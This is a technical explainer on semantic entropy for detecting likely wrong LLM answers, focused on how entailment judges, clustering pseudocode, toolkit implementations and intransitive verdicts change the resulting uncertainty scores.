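# Grouping sampled answers by mutual entailment, and how the result depends on the entailment judge

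## How sampled answers are grouped by mutual entailment

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer to a question. To compute it, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The score is low if nearly all the answers fall into one group and high if they scatter. It is mainly used to find answers that are likely to be wrong, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will often give a different answer each time.

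Grouping sampled answers requires deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. With thousands of questions and ten answers to each, people cannot do this by hand, so a second model, called the judge, does it. The usual test is mutual entailment, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each follows from the other. The judge makes mistakes, and these affect the score.

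Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy and the grouping procedure in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) changed the formula, added a version that works without access to the model's probabilities, and tried general-purpose language models as judges. Most later work starts from one of these two papers.

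### Wording and meaning

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. The entropy over the possible answers is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each answer and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when a single answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads more evenly over more answers.

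Computed this way, entropy treats every string of words as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented probabilities for answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Possible answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

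Both rows have the same three probabilities, so they have the same entropy over wordings. But variation between "Paris" and "It's Paris" doesn't reflect uncertainty about anything a user cares about. Counting the two as one answer with probability 0.9 reduces the entropy to −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.33, most of which comes from London.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by Oxford's OATML group with the same title as the 2024 paper, distinguishes having many ways to say the same thing from having many things to say. Ordinary entropy mixes the two, especially for long answers, because a full sentence can be rephrased in more ways than a name can.

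### Entailment, and what makes a group

Text A entails text B if B follows from A. Entailment can hold in only one direction. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) train models to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the first text is "Paris is the capital of France", the label is entailment for "France has a capital", contradiction for "Lyon is the capital of France", and neutral for "Paris has mild winters", because the first text neither implies it nor rules it out.

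Two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances, which is a reasonable working definition of having the same meaning. Logical mutual entailment is an equivalence relation: every text is equivalent to itself (reflexivity), if A is equivalent to B then B is equivalent to A (symmetry), and if A is equivalent to B and B to C then A is equivalent to C (transitivity). Each answer therefore belongs to exactly one group, and the group sizes are well defined. A judge's verdicts may not form an equivalence relation, because a model that labels pairs one at a time can label A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A not equivalent to C.

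In the published procedure, a new answer joins an existing cluster if the judge finds that the answer and one member of that cluster entail each other. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. Some versions relax the requirement that entailment hold in both directions.

The use of entailment to define sameness of meaning is much older than current language models. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1968 paper by Peter Culicover on paraphrase and information retrieval. In 2009 Padó and colleagues used features taken from entailment to score machine translations by their semantic equivalence to a reference translation, and a year later Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis surveyed paraphrasing and textual entailment as one field. Kuhn and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use the two-way test to identify answers with the same meaning in question answering. The older work mostly tested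 whether one text was a good substitute for another, while Kuhn and colleagues use the verdicts to calculate a probability distribution, which each verdict can change.

### From clusters to a score

Write $x$ for the question, $s$ for an answer and $c$ for a cluster. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

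$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so in practice the sums run over a sample. The two Oxford papers do this differently. Kuhn and colleagues take the unweighted average of −log p over the clusters in the sample. As printed, their formula gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one, so the result for the second row of the Paris table is 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one, then weight each cluster by its probability, as in the definition above. According to OATML, this change gave much better results. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gets the weights right another way, by averaging over the sampled answers, so that a meaning drawn nine times counts nine times.

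Rescaling is also needed because Farquhar and colleagues adjust for answer length. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they multiply many factors, so the method averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens before summing across answers. These sums can exceed one, so without rescaling they would not be probabilities.

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities. For that case Farquhar and colleagues proposed discrete semantic entropy, which replaces the probability of a cluster with its share of the $M$ sampled answers:

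$$DSE(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{|c|}{M}\,\log \frac{|c|}{M}.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about France ten times, and six answers say Paris in various wordings, three say Lyon and one says Marseille. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers fell in one cluster, and log 10, about 2.30, if each had its own. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by that maximum, so scores from samples of different sizes all range from 0 to 1. The example then scores 0.39.

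Software packages differ in which answers they count. In an example from CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy*, the documentation for a toolkit named UQLM, a model answers a multiple-choice question once and then ten more times, giving seven Es and four As. The reported entropy of 0.655 is what the formula gives for 7/11 and 4/11, so it includes the original answer. Leaving that answer out would have made the entropy 0.673. A model that repeats the same mistake appears certain by this measure. For another question on the same page, all eleven answers are B and the entropy is zero, but the correct answer is A.

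The usual sample is ten answers, which is small. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from small samples with semantic entropy from a hundred answers. The discrete score was too low on average, as statistical theory predicts, because meanings missing from the sample contribute nothing to it. This error comes from sampling and would remain with a perfect entailment judge. But their reference value is also an entropy over clusters, so the comparison does not measure how much error the clustering adds.

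### The two kinds of judge

An NLI classifier is the kind of judge that needs less compute. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a Microsoft model that reads text but does not generate it. They used a version fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of human-labeled sentence pairs. For each verdict, the classifier reads the question, one answer, a separator, the question again and the other answer, then returns one of the three labels. Swapping the two question-and-answer pairs tests the opposite direction. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each judged in both directions, so a question needs at most 90 verdicts, and fewer when the answers fall into a few clusters.

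The judge is given the question because short answers often assert nothing by themselves. "Paris" alone is neither true nor false, and nothing follows from it. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it makes a claim that entails, and is entailed by, "The capital of France is Paris." The question can also distinguish answers that would pass as near-synonyms elsewhere. OATML describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although in that context they are different answers and one of them is wrong. Evidently, supplying the question does not ensure that the judge uses it properly.

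The other kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues give the model the question and the two answers, ask "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" and request a reply of entailment, contradiction or neutral. They tried LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of errors. For checking claims in biographies, they went back to DeBERTa, with a relaxed version of the test.

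Both Oxford papers give the size of DeBERTa-large, the field's standard judge, as 1.5 billion parameters, apparently because of a mix-up with a larger model in the same family. DeBERTa-large has 24 layers and about 350 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, which makes it about a quarter of the stated size. Microsoft's *DeBERTa* model card for the version fine-tuned on MNLI gives no parameter count. The 1.5 billion figure appears on Microsoft's card for V2-XXLarge, which has 48 layers, and *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper behind the family, also treats the 1.5-billion-parameter model as a separate, scaled-up version. The error doesn't weaken the argument in which it appears, that judging takes little compute compared with generating the answers, because a smaller judge takes even less.

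Microsoft reports that this judge is 91.3% accurate on MNLI test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 91.1% accurate on pairs from other genres. Those pairs are ordinary sentences, however, and a question with a one-word answer attached is a rather different kind of text.

### Which judges researchers use now

OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the 2024 sentence-length experiments with their original judge. The older classifier is still the default judge in two widely available toolkits, UQLM and LM-Polygraph (*Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.deberta*), and papers from October and November 2026 use it.

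Even papers that use the same classifier apply it differently. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in each direction. This is slightly stricter than taking the most likely of three labels, which may have a probability of only 0.45. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits the text of each pair to 100 tokens in some runs, so the judge never receives anything beyond that point. *SENECA* (2026) instead uses a fine-tuned version of DeBERTaV3, a later model in the same family. It puts the question before each answer but removes the instruction to reply in one brief sentence.

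Prompted judges have diversified more. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, classifies some methods by whether an NLI model or a language model decides if answers mean the same thing, and calls language models more flexible. This flexibility comes from the prompt, which can change what counts as the same. *VISTA* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, which answers yes or no in each direction. Its prompt includes the instruction "Ignore differences in wording or detail level" and shows the two responses but not the question. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, replaces pairwise entailment with a single step in which GPT-5-mini receives all the answers at once and groups them by clinical meaning. The paper argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. This is fair, but two reasonable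 groupings of the same answers can have quite different entropies.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The judge separated the two answers, so the entropy rose and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable error. The judge applied the definition of mutual entailment correctly, because the year does not entail the day, but the definition did not suit the purpose of detecting errors. Instructing the judge to disregard detail, as the prompt in *VISTA* does, would probably have merged the answers, but would probably also merge them for a question where the exact day matters.

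### How the score inherits the judge's verdicts

Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.5 and two right ones have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues give the reverse definition, in which the correct answer has the higher uncertainty, but this must be a slip, since they expect uncertain answers to be wrong more often. McCabe and colleagues state the definition correctly.

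Grouping improves AUROC considerably. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The earlier paper shows the judge's contribution more directly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers formed an average of 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the clusters, without using probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. Most of the signal on TriviaQA was therefore already in the clusters, which depend on the judge's verdicts. The count was less effective on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

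Those verdicts can change the entropy substantially, even when the answers stay the same. In the example with six answers for Paris, three for Lyon and one for Marseille, the entropy was 0.90. If the judge wrongly splits the Paris answers into groups of four and two, the entropy rises to 1.28. If the judge instead merges Lyon with Marseille, it falls to 0.67. A system that declines to answer whenever the entropy exceeds 1 would decline only after the false split.

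AUROC is less sensitive to judge errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge inflated every entropy by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but any fixed cut-off would become useless. Errors that affect some questions more than others can change the order, and therefore AUROC. *Anchor and Check* (2026) normally counts short answers as the same only if they match exactly after light normalisation, but it reran two question-answering tasks with a small NLI model as judge. AUROC dropped by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relies on agreement between answers, while comparisons between methods over the full set of tasks shifted by no more than 0.4 points. The paper claims robustness only under that NLI model, noting that one wrong merge can change the size of several clusters when entropy is computed over ten samples.

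## The clustering procedure as published and as coded

The standard clustering procedure is about a dozen lines of pseudocode in an appendix to the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. The pseudocode does not quite do what the paper describes, so anyone who implements it has to fill a gap. Later papers and software fill it in different ways. They also differ in when they count two answers as the same and in what text they give the judge. Any of these choices can change the clusters, even if the judge stays the same.

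### Algorithm 1 step by step

Algorithm 1 begins by putting the first answer in a cluster by itself. It then takes the remaining answers in turn and does the following with each:

1. Take an existing cluster and pick out its first member, the representative.
2. Ask the judge whether the representative entails the new answer, with the question placed before both.
3. Ask the judge whether the new answer entails the representative.
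4. If both verdicts are entailment, add the new answer to the cluster.
5. Repeat for the other clusters, then give the new answer a cluster of its own.

The obvious intention is that step 5 creates a cluster only for an answer that matched nothing. Suppose a model gives five answers to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the judge makes no mistakes:

| New answer | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
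| 1. Mary Shelley | Nothing | Starts the first cluster |
| 2. It was Mary Shelley. | Answer 1 | Joins the first cluster |
| 3. Percy Shelley | Answer 1 | Starts the second cluster |
| 4. Mary Shelley wrote it. | Answer 1 | Joins the first cluster |
| 5. Lord Byron | Answers 1 and 3 | Starts the third cluster |

This takes five comparisons, or ten verdicts. The five answers form clusters of three, one and one, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.95.

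The procedure never compares answer 4 with answer 2, although they end up in the same cluster. Farquhar and colleagues justify this by transitivity, which means any member can represent the cluster and the choice of the first member is arbitrary. If a judge's verdicts are not transitive, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

### The missing exit

In the printed pseudocode, the line that creates a new cluster comes after the loop over existing clusters and has no condition, so it runs for every answer, including those that have just joined a cluster. The loop also doesn't exit after a match, so it goes on to compare the answer with the remaining clusters.

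Algorithm 1, followed literally, sorts the *Frankenstein* answers into five overlapping clusters: {1, 2, 4}, {2, 4}, {3}, {4} and {5}. The clusters have eight members in total because answers 2 and 4 are counted more than once. With the shares rescaled to sum to one, the entropy is 1.49 instead of 0.95. If all five answers named Mary Shelley, the clusters would have five, four, three, two and one members. The entropy should then be 0 but would again be 1.49, so a score computed this way could barely distinguish agreement from disagreement.

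Kuhn and colleagues cannot have run this version, because it produces exactly ten clusters from any ten answers, and their average cluster counts on TriviaQA were below four. Their comment beside the faulty line describes the answer as semantically distinct, and Farquhar and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that an answer gets its own cluster if it does not share a meaning with any existing cluster.

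After a match, a working version has to skip to the next answer or record that a match occurred. Just adding a command to leave the loop is not enough, because the program would then run the line that creates a new cluster.

### Strict and relaxed rules

With three labels and two directions, a judge can return nine combinations of verdicts on a pair of answers. The strict rule, which Algorithm 1 uses, counts the answers as the same only if the verdict is entailment in both directions. The relaxed rule also allows entailment in one direction and neutral in the other, so it accepts three of the nine combinations instead of one.

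| Verdicts in the two directions | Example | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment and entailment | "Paris", "It's Paris" | Same | Same |
| Entailment and neutral | "1 October 1998", "1998" | Different | Same |
| Neutral and neutral | "A physicist", "A Nobel laureate" | Different | Different |
| At least one contradiction | "Paris", "Lyon" | Different | Different |

Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule for biographies because DeBERTa, the judge in that experiment, had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning that it detected a smaller share of true entailments. Lower recall affects the strict rule more because the judge must detect entailment in both directions. Suppose a judge detects 90% of true entailments, labels the rest neutral, and makes errors independently in the two directions. The strict rule then joins 81% of the pairs that belong together,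 and the relaxed rule joins 99%. The real gain is probably smaller, since a phrase that causes an error in one direction may well cause one in the other.

The design of the biography experiment also favours the relaxed rule. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography written by GPT-4 into single factual claims and had a model write six questions for each claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the clustering covered those three answers and the original claim. The claim is a full sentence, but the prompt for the new answers asks for as few words as possible, such as a name or a place. The claim often contains something that the short answer leaves out, so the claim entails the answer but the answer does not entail the claim. The strict rule would count that as disagreement.

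Under the relaxed rule, a vague answer can match two clusters that contradict each other, even if every verdict from the judge is correct. For example, "in 1994" and "in 1998" both entail "in the 1990s", so the rule treats "in the 1990s" as equivalent to each of them.

### Answers that match two clusters

Algorithm 1 does not cover the case where an answer matches two clusters, because this cannot happen if sameness is transitive. Real verdicts are not always transitive, so an answer can match two clusters, and a program may put it in the first matching cluster, the last, or all of them.

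In one example, the question is when BSkyB launched its digital service. The first of ten answers is 1 October 1998 and the second is 1 March 1998. Of the other eight, four give the October date and four give only the year. Under the relaxed rule, the four that give only the year would match both cluster representatives, 1 October 1998 and 1 March 1998.

| Treatment of an answer with two matches | Cluster sizes | Entropy |
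|---|---|---|
| It joins the first matching cluster | 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| It joins the last matching cluster | 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| It joins both | 9 and 5, overlapping | 0.65 after rescaling |

All three treatments produce two clusters. More generally, the choice of treatment never changes the number of clusters, as long as an answer starts a new cluster exactly when it matches no earlier representative. The choice therefore doesn't affect a score that only counts clusters, but in this example it more than doubles the entropy.

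In the LM-Polygraph toolkit, *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_classes* applies the strict rule to the first member of each cluster, stops at the first match, and creates a new cluster only if there is none. This is the most natural reading of what Kuhn and colleagues meant.

In the pseudocode of *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a response can end up in the last cluster it matches instead of the first. The paper uses clustering to look for topics on which a model's responses are unusually uniform and out of line with those of other models. Its Algorithm 2 swaps the order of the loops. It assigns a new cluster number to the first response without one, compares that response with every later one, and gives the same number to those that match. Then it moves to the next response without a number. But it never checks whether the later responses already have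 numbers, so a later pass can overwrite an assignment made in an earlier one. The paper's written description contradicts the pseudocode. It limits the comparisons to unassigned responses and states that assignments never change, so a response would stay in the first cluster it matches.

The discrepancy has little effect on their audit. Min and colleagues sample six responses to each prompt and treat a model as suspiciously uniform only if the entropy is at most 0.3. A split of five responses to one already has an entropy of 0.45, so only responses that form a single cluster meet the threshold, and the number of clusters is the same whichever match is kept. Overwriting could still affect the comparison between models, because it can change which cluster is largest, and each model is represented by an answer from its largest cluster. A false split matters more, because one missed equivalence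 with the representative is enough to push a uniform set of responses above the threshold.

Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, reproduce the original gap. They develop a statistical method for estimating quantities such as entropy when a sample has missed some categories, and test it on clusters formed from ten answers per question. Their Algorithm 4, which they credit to the 2024 Oxford paper, has neither an exit after a match nor a condition on the line that creates a new cluster, so, read literally, it lets an answer join several clusters and also gives every answer its own. Ten answers that all agree would form clusters of ten, nine, eight, down to one. Since the method uses only the cluster sizes, it would estimate great variety where there was none. Ma and Yang describe the procedure in prose as greedily combining answers with equivalent meaning,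 so their program probably did that, but anyone who coded the printed lines would get different results.

### What the judge reads and how a program uses the verdict

Algorithm 1 places the context, written x, before each answer. For a trivia question, the context is just the question. For CoQA, the model that produces the answers also receives a passage and the earlier turns of a conversation, and elsewhere in the paper x includes all of these. Kuhn and colleagues refer in the main text to pairs of questions and answers, which suggests that the judge does not receive the passage, but a literal implementation of the pseudocode would supply the passage twice in every comparison.

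Ma and Yang leave the question out of the judge's input in their pseudocode but include it in their prompt. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix*, which collects the verdicts for the clustering step, passes DeBERTa pairs of answers without the question. Under the strict rule, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should then fall into different clusters, because nothing in the classifier's input shows what question "Paris" answers. For a different uncertainty score, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_density* has an option, on by default, to join the original input to the answers.

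Length limits also differ. LM-Polygraph sets none when it prepares the pairs, while *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* truncates them at 100 tokens in some runs. If the question comes first and the program truncates from the end, a long question leaves less room for the answer, and two answers that differ only in their last words may become identical. Long answers are a problem even without truncation. Min and colleagues allow responses of up to 1,000 tokens, and two texts of that length almost never entail each other completely. If such responses end up in one cluster, the judge is probably applying a looser standard than the strict rule, perhaps comparing only the main point.

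A program must also turn the judge's output into a verdict. With a classifier, it can take the most probable label, as LM-Polygraph does, or require a minimum probability. With a prompted model, it has to interpret a written reply. Min and colleagues convert the reply to lower case and check whether it contains the word "entailment", so a reply of "neutral, since there is no entailment" would count as entailment. Their prompt requests one of three labels, so such replies may be rare, but the printed algorithm has no check for them. Ma and Yang use a nearly identical prompt, but theirs tells the judge to respond "only" with a label and ends with the word "Response", which should make extra sentences less likely.

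LM-Polygraph relies on the entailment judge even to group identical answers. To save computation, it removes duplicate texts, scores every ordered pair of the remaining ones, including each text paired with itself, and copies the results back to the duplicates. If a model answers "Paris" twice, the two answers share a cluster only if DeBERTa classifies "Paris" as entailing "Paris". It presumably does so nearly always, but a check for identical strings would guarantee that identical answers share a cluster.

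Some decisions are made before the judge compares any answers. A model that continues past its answer may write another question and answer it, so Kuhn and colleagues cut each answer at markers such as "Q:" and "Question:". Their released code cleans the answers in one script and clusters them in the next, according to its README. If some of the extra text remained, the judge could treat two otherwise identical answers as different. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty for a question to its maximum, regardless of the clusters, if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unclear".

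The code that turns clusters into a score also varies. By default, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers in a cluster, so an answer that appears six times contributes six times. A separate setting counts each distinct wording once. The default then averages −log p over the sampled answers, where p is the probability of the answer's cluster. The documentation attributes this to Kuhn and colleagues, although their printed formula averages over clusters. The alternative "direct" setting calculates −p log p for each cluster but adds the result once for every answer in it. Two users of the package can therefore report quite different semantic entropies for the same answers and verdicts. With cluster shares as the probabilities, the three *Frankenstein* clusters have an entropy of 0.95 under the default average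 and 1.56 under "direct".

### How many verdicts ten answers need

The procedure compares each new answer with one representative per cluster and stops at the first match. It needs the fewest verdicts when all the answers agree. With ten answers, the second to tenth then need one comparison each, for a total of nine comparisons and 18 verdicts. If all ten answers differ, the procedure compares every pair and needs the full 90 verdicts.

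Suppose $M$ answers form $K$ clusters. The answers that start clusters need $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons between them. Each of the other $M-K$ answers needs between one and $K$ comparisons, depending on which cluster it joins. Each comparison takes two verdicts, one in each direction, so ten answers need between 18 and 34 verdicts if they form two clusters, and between 24 and 60 if they form four. The TriviaQA averages are close to two and four clusters for right and wrong answers respectively, so a question that the model gets wrong usually needs more verdicts.

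Not all of the coded variants make this saving. The table below is for ten differently worded answers, with no stored verdicts from earlier comparisons. In the middle column, the answers alternate between two meanings.

| Version | All agree | Two meanings | All differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative, stopping at the first match | 18 | 26 | 90 |
| Kuhn and colleagues and Ma and Yang, as printed | 90 | 90 | 90 |
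| Min and colleagues, as printed | 18 | 34 | 90 |
| LM-Polygraph | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LM-Polygraph's total of 100 comes from scoring all ten texts against all ten. It compares only distinct wordings, so ten answers with three distinct wordings need nine verdicts. The representative method needs at least 18 for ten answers if it judges every repeat again. Min and colleagues also avoid judging repeats again, by storing each verdict under a fingerprint of the prompt that produced it.

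The strict rule also makes the second verdict unnecessary whenever the first is not entailment, because the two answers then cannot be equivalent. None of the three printed algorithms skips it. Doing so would reduce the number of verdicts for ten unrelated answers from 90 to 45. Under the relaxed rule, the second verdict can be skipped only after a contradiction, because after a neutral first verdict the result still depends on the second.

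These reductions matter more with a prompted judge than with DeBERTa, because each verdict is then a separate request to a language model. The audit by Min and colleagues covers 360 prompts and five models, with six responses from each model to each prompt. Clustering these takes between 18,000 and 54,000 verdicts if no stored verdicts are reused. The biography experiment by Farquhar and colleagues has 150 claims, six questions per claim and four texts per question, so it needs at most 10,800 verdicts, which a small classifier can easily handle.

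Comparing answers only with a cluster's representative requires fewer verdicts, but it doesn't check whether the other members are consistent with each other. If all ten sampled answers join one cluster, the procedure makes nine comparisons and skips the other 36 pairs. LM-Polygraph already has verdicts on those pairs when it forms clusters, so it could check them without calling the judge again, but its clustering code uses only the verdicts that involve a representative.

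## Why the order of comparison can change the clusters

If the judge's verdicts are transitive, a new answer needs to be compared with only one representative of each cluster. Suppose a cluster contains answers A and B, with A as its representative, and C is the next answer. Because A and B match, transitivity means that if C matches either one, it also matches the other. Comparing C with A therefore shows whether C belongs in the cluster, and the answers form the same clusters in any order.

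If verdicts are not transitive, three answers are enough to break this guarantee. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The clusters then depend on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Clusters | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A, B} and {C} | 0.64 |
| B | {A, B, C} | 0 |
| C | {B, C} and {A} | 0.64 |

The order of the other two answers makes no difference here. All three are random draws from the same model, so which one comes first is arbitrary, but a third of the possible orderings make the model look completely certain.

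Kuhn and colleagues rely on transitivity in the main text of their paper but qualify it in an appendix. They acknowledge that the classifier makes errors and is "slightly 'soft'", meaning that it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The clusters might therefore depend on the order of comparison. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs, and they leave the issue to future clustering algorithms.

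However, inspecting the clusters is a weak test of this. Someone who sees {A, B} and {C} will find both groups reasonable and cannot tell that another order would have put all three answers in one group. A better test would be to shuffle the same ten answers many times, cluster each ordering and compare the entropies. With the verdicts on all pairs stored, this needs no extra calls to the judge. Kuhn and colleagues report no such figures. Their reply is most plausible for short trivia answers, many of which are identical strings.

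### Intransitivity without errors

With a perfect judge, the strict rule is transitive. If A and B entail each other, and B and C entail each other, then so do A and C. The relaxed rule, which accepts entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicts the other, is not transitive even then.

An extended version of the BSkyB example from Farquhar and colleagues illustrates the problem. Suppose LLaMA 2 had also given a second full date for the launch, so that four of its ten answers are "1 October 1998", two are "1998" and four are "2 October 1998". Each full date entails the year, and the two full dates contradict each other. A judge that makes no mistakes then produces these results:

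| Rule and order | Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, any order | 4, 4 and 2 | 1.055 |
| Relaxed rule, a full date first | 6 and 4 | 0.673 |
| Relaxed rule, "1998" first | 10 | 0 |

If "1 October 1998" comes first, the two year-only answers join its cluster and the 2 October answers form another. If "2 October 1998" comes first, the year-only answers join that cluster instead, and the 1 October answers form the other. But if "1998" comes first, it becomes the representative and every full date joins its cluster. The procedure then never compares the two dates with each other, so a model that is evenly split between them gets the same score as a model that is certain.

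In a random ordering, "1998" comes first one time in five. A system that declines to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.5 would therefore decline in 80% of orderings and answer in the other 20%, given the same ten answers.

The relaxed rule fails here because two answers can each be compatible with a third without being compatible with each other. It can also fail when no answers contradict each other. Asked who Lise Meitner was, a model might answer "an Austrian physicist", "a physicist" and "an Austrian". The first answer entails each of the others, but neither of those entails or contradicts the other. All three form one cluster if the first answer is the representative, but "an Austrian" gets its own cluster if "a physicist" is the representative.

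In both examples, the result is more sensible when the most specific answer comes first. The order therefore matters in the biography experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which used the relaxed rule. Putting the original claim first makes the judge compare all three short answers with it. If a vague answer came first, the claim and an answer that contradicts it could both join the vague answer's cluster, and the contradiction would not affect the entropy.

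One-way entailment is common among sampled answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DeBERTa-large to judge answers from eight models on four question-answering datasets, and counted the questions where at least one entailment between clusters ran only one way. The average share was 64% on TriviaQA, 81% on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, 88% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 93% on SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages. These shares overstate how often order matters under the relaxed rule, because order dependence also requires a third answer that matches only one of the two answers. The count also includes pairs with the same meaning for which the judge missed one direction.

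### How often real verdicts are intransitive

Dong and colleagues also checked DeBERTa-large's verdicts on triples of sampled answers for transitivity, and report that one-way entailment was transitive 97.0% of the time. This figure is most informative if it covers only triples in which the judge found that A entails B and B entails C, because any other triple satisfies transitivity automatically. Mutual entailment is probably somewhat less transitive, since A must entail C and C must also entail A. If failures in the two directions were independent, the rate would be 0.97², or about 94%.

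*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) also found transitivity violations in two older NLI models, BERT (a predecessor of DeBERTa) and an LSTM (an earlier type of network). Both models violated symmetry more often than transitivity. Symmetry requires that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. When BERT labeled a pair as a contradiction, swapping the two sentences led to an inconsistent label about 60% of the time. Training on more labeled examples reduced the symmetry violations but not the transitivity violations. Adding a penalty for inconsistency during training nearly eliminated both.

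DeBERTa-large appears to be more consistent about contradictions, with a symmetry rate of 92.8% in the test by Dong and colleagues, although the two papers may not count violations in the same way. Asymmetric verdicts do not create order effects by themselves, because the clustering procedure checks both directions before deciding on a pair. They do affect the relaxed rule, because a contradiction in either direction keeps two answers apart.

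Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, tested whether models could chain two inferences, using sentences with verbs that take a clause, such as "know". For example, "Ann knows that a dog barked" entails "A dog barked", which entails "An animal barked", so a consistent model should also find that the first sentence entails the last. The models did not do this reliably, which suggests that they had not learned to combine inferences they could make separately.

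All three papers studied trained classifiers, so their results may not apply to prompted judges such as GPT-3.5. A prompted judge could be more consistent because it is a stronger model, or less consistent because its reply can vary from one call to the next. Transitivity rates are also only indirect evidence about clustering, because an intransitive triple does not affect the clusters if the procedure never uses the verdict that violates transitivity.

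Some intransitivity comes from the judge's tolerance for small differences rather than from random error. Such a judge may match "about 50 km" with "about 53 km", and "about 53 km" with "about 56 km", but not "about 50 km" with "about 56 km". Each verdict is defensible, but any judge with some tolerance will behave this way on answers that vary gradually. Improving its accuracy would not help unless it also became less tolerant.

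### How random errors accumulate

Even a small error rate per pair can often change the clusters. Suppose that ten differently worded answers all have the same meaning, that the judge correctly matches any two of them with probability 0.95, and that its errors on different pairs are independent. All ten stay in one cluster only if the judge matches each of the other nine to the representative, which happens with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63.

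The entropy should be zero for all such questions, but 37% of them get a positive score. In about 30% of questions, exactly one answer fails to match the representative, which leaves clusters of nine and one and an entropy of 0.33. In another 7%, at least two answers fail, and the entropy is usually 0.50 or more. The chance of a false split rises with the sample size, from 19% with five answers to 62% with twenty.

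These splits also depend on order. The judge matches all 45 pairs correctly with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. For the other 90% of questions, it misses at least one pair, so an ordering that begins with either answer in that pair produces a false split. Another ordering will usually avoid the split, provided that some answer matches all the others.

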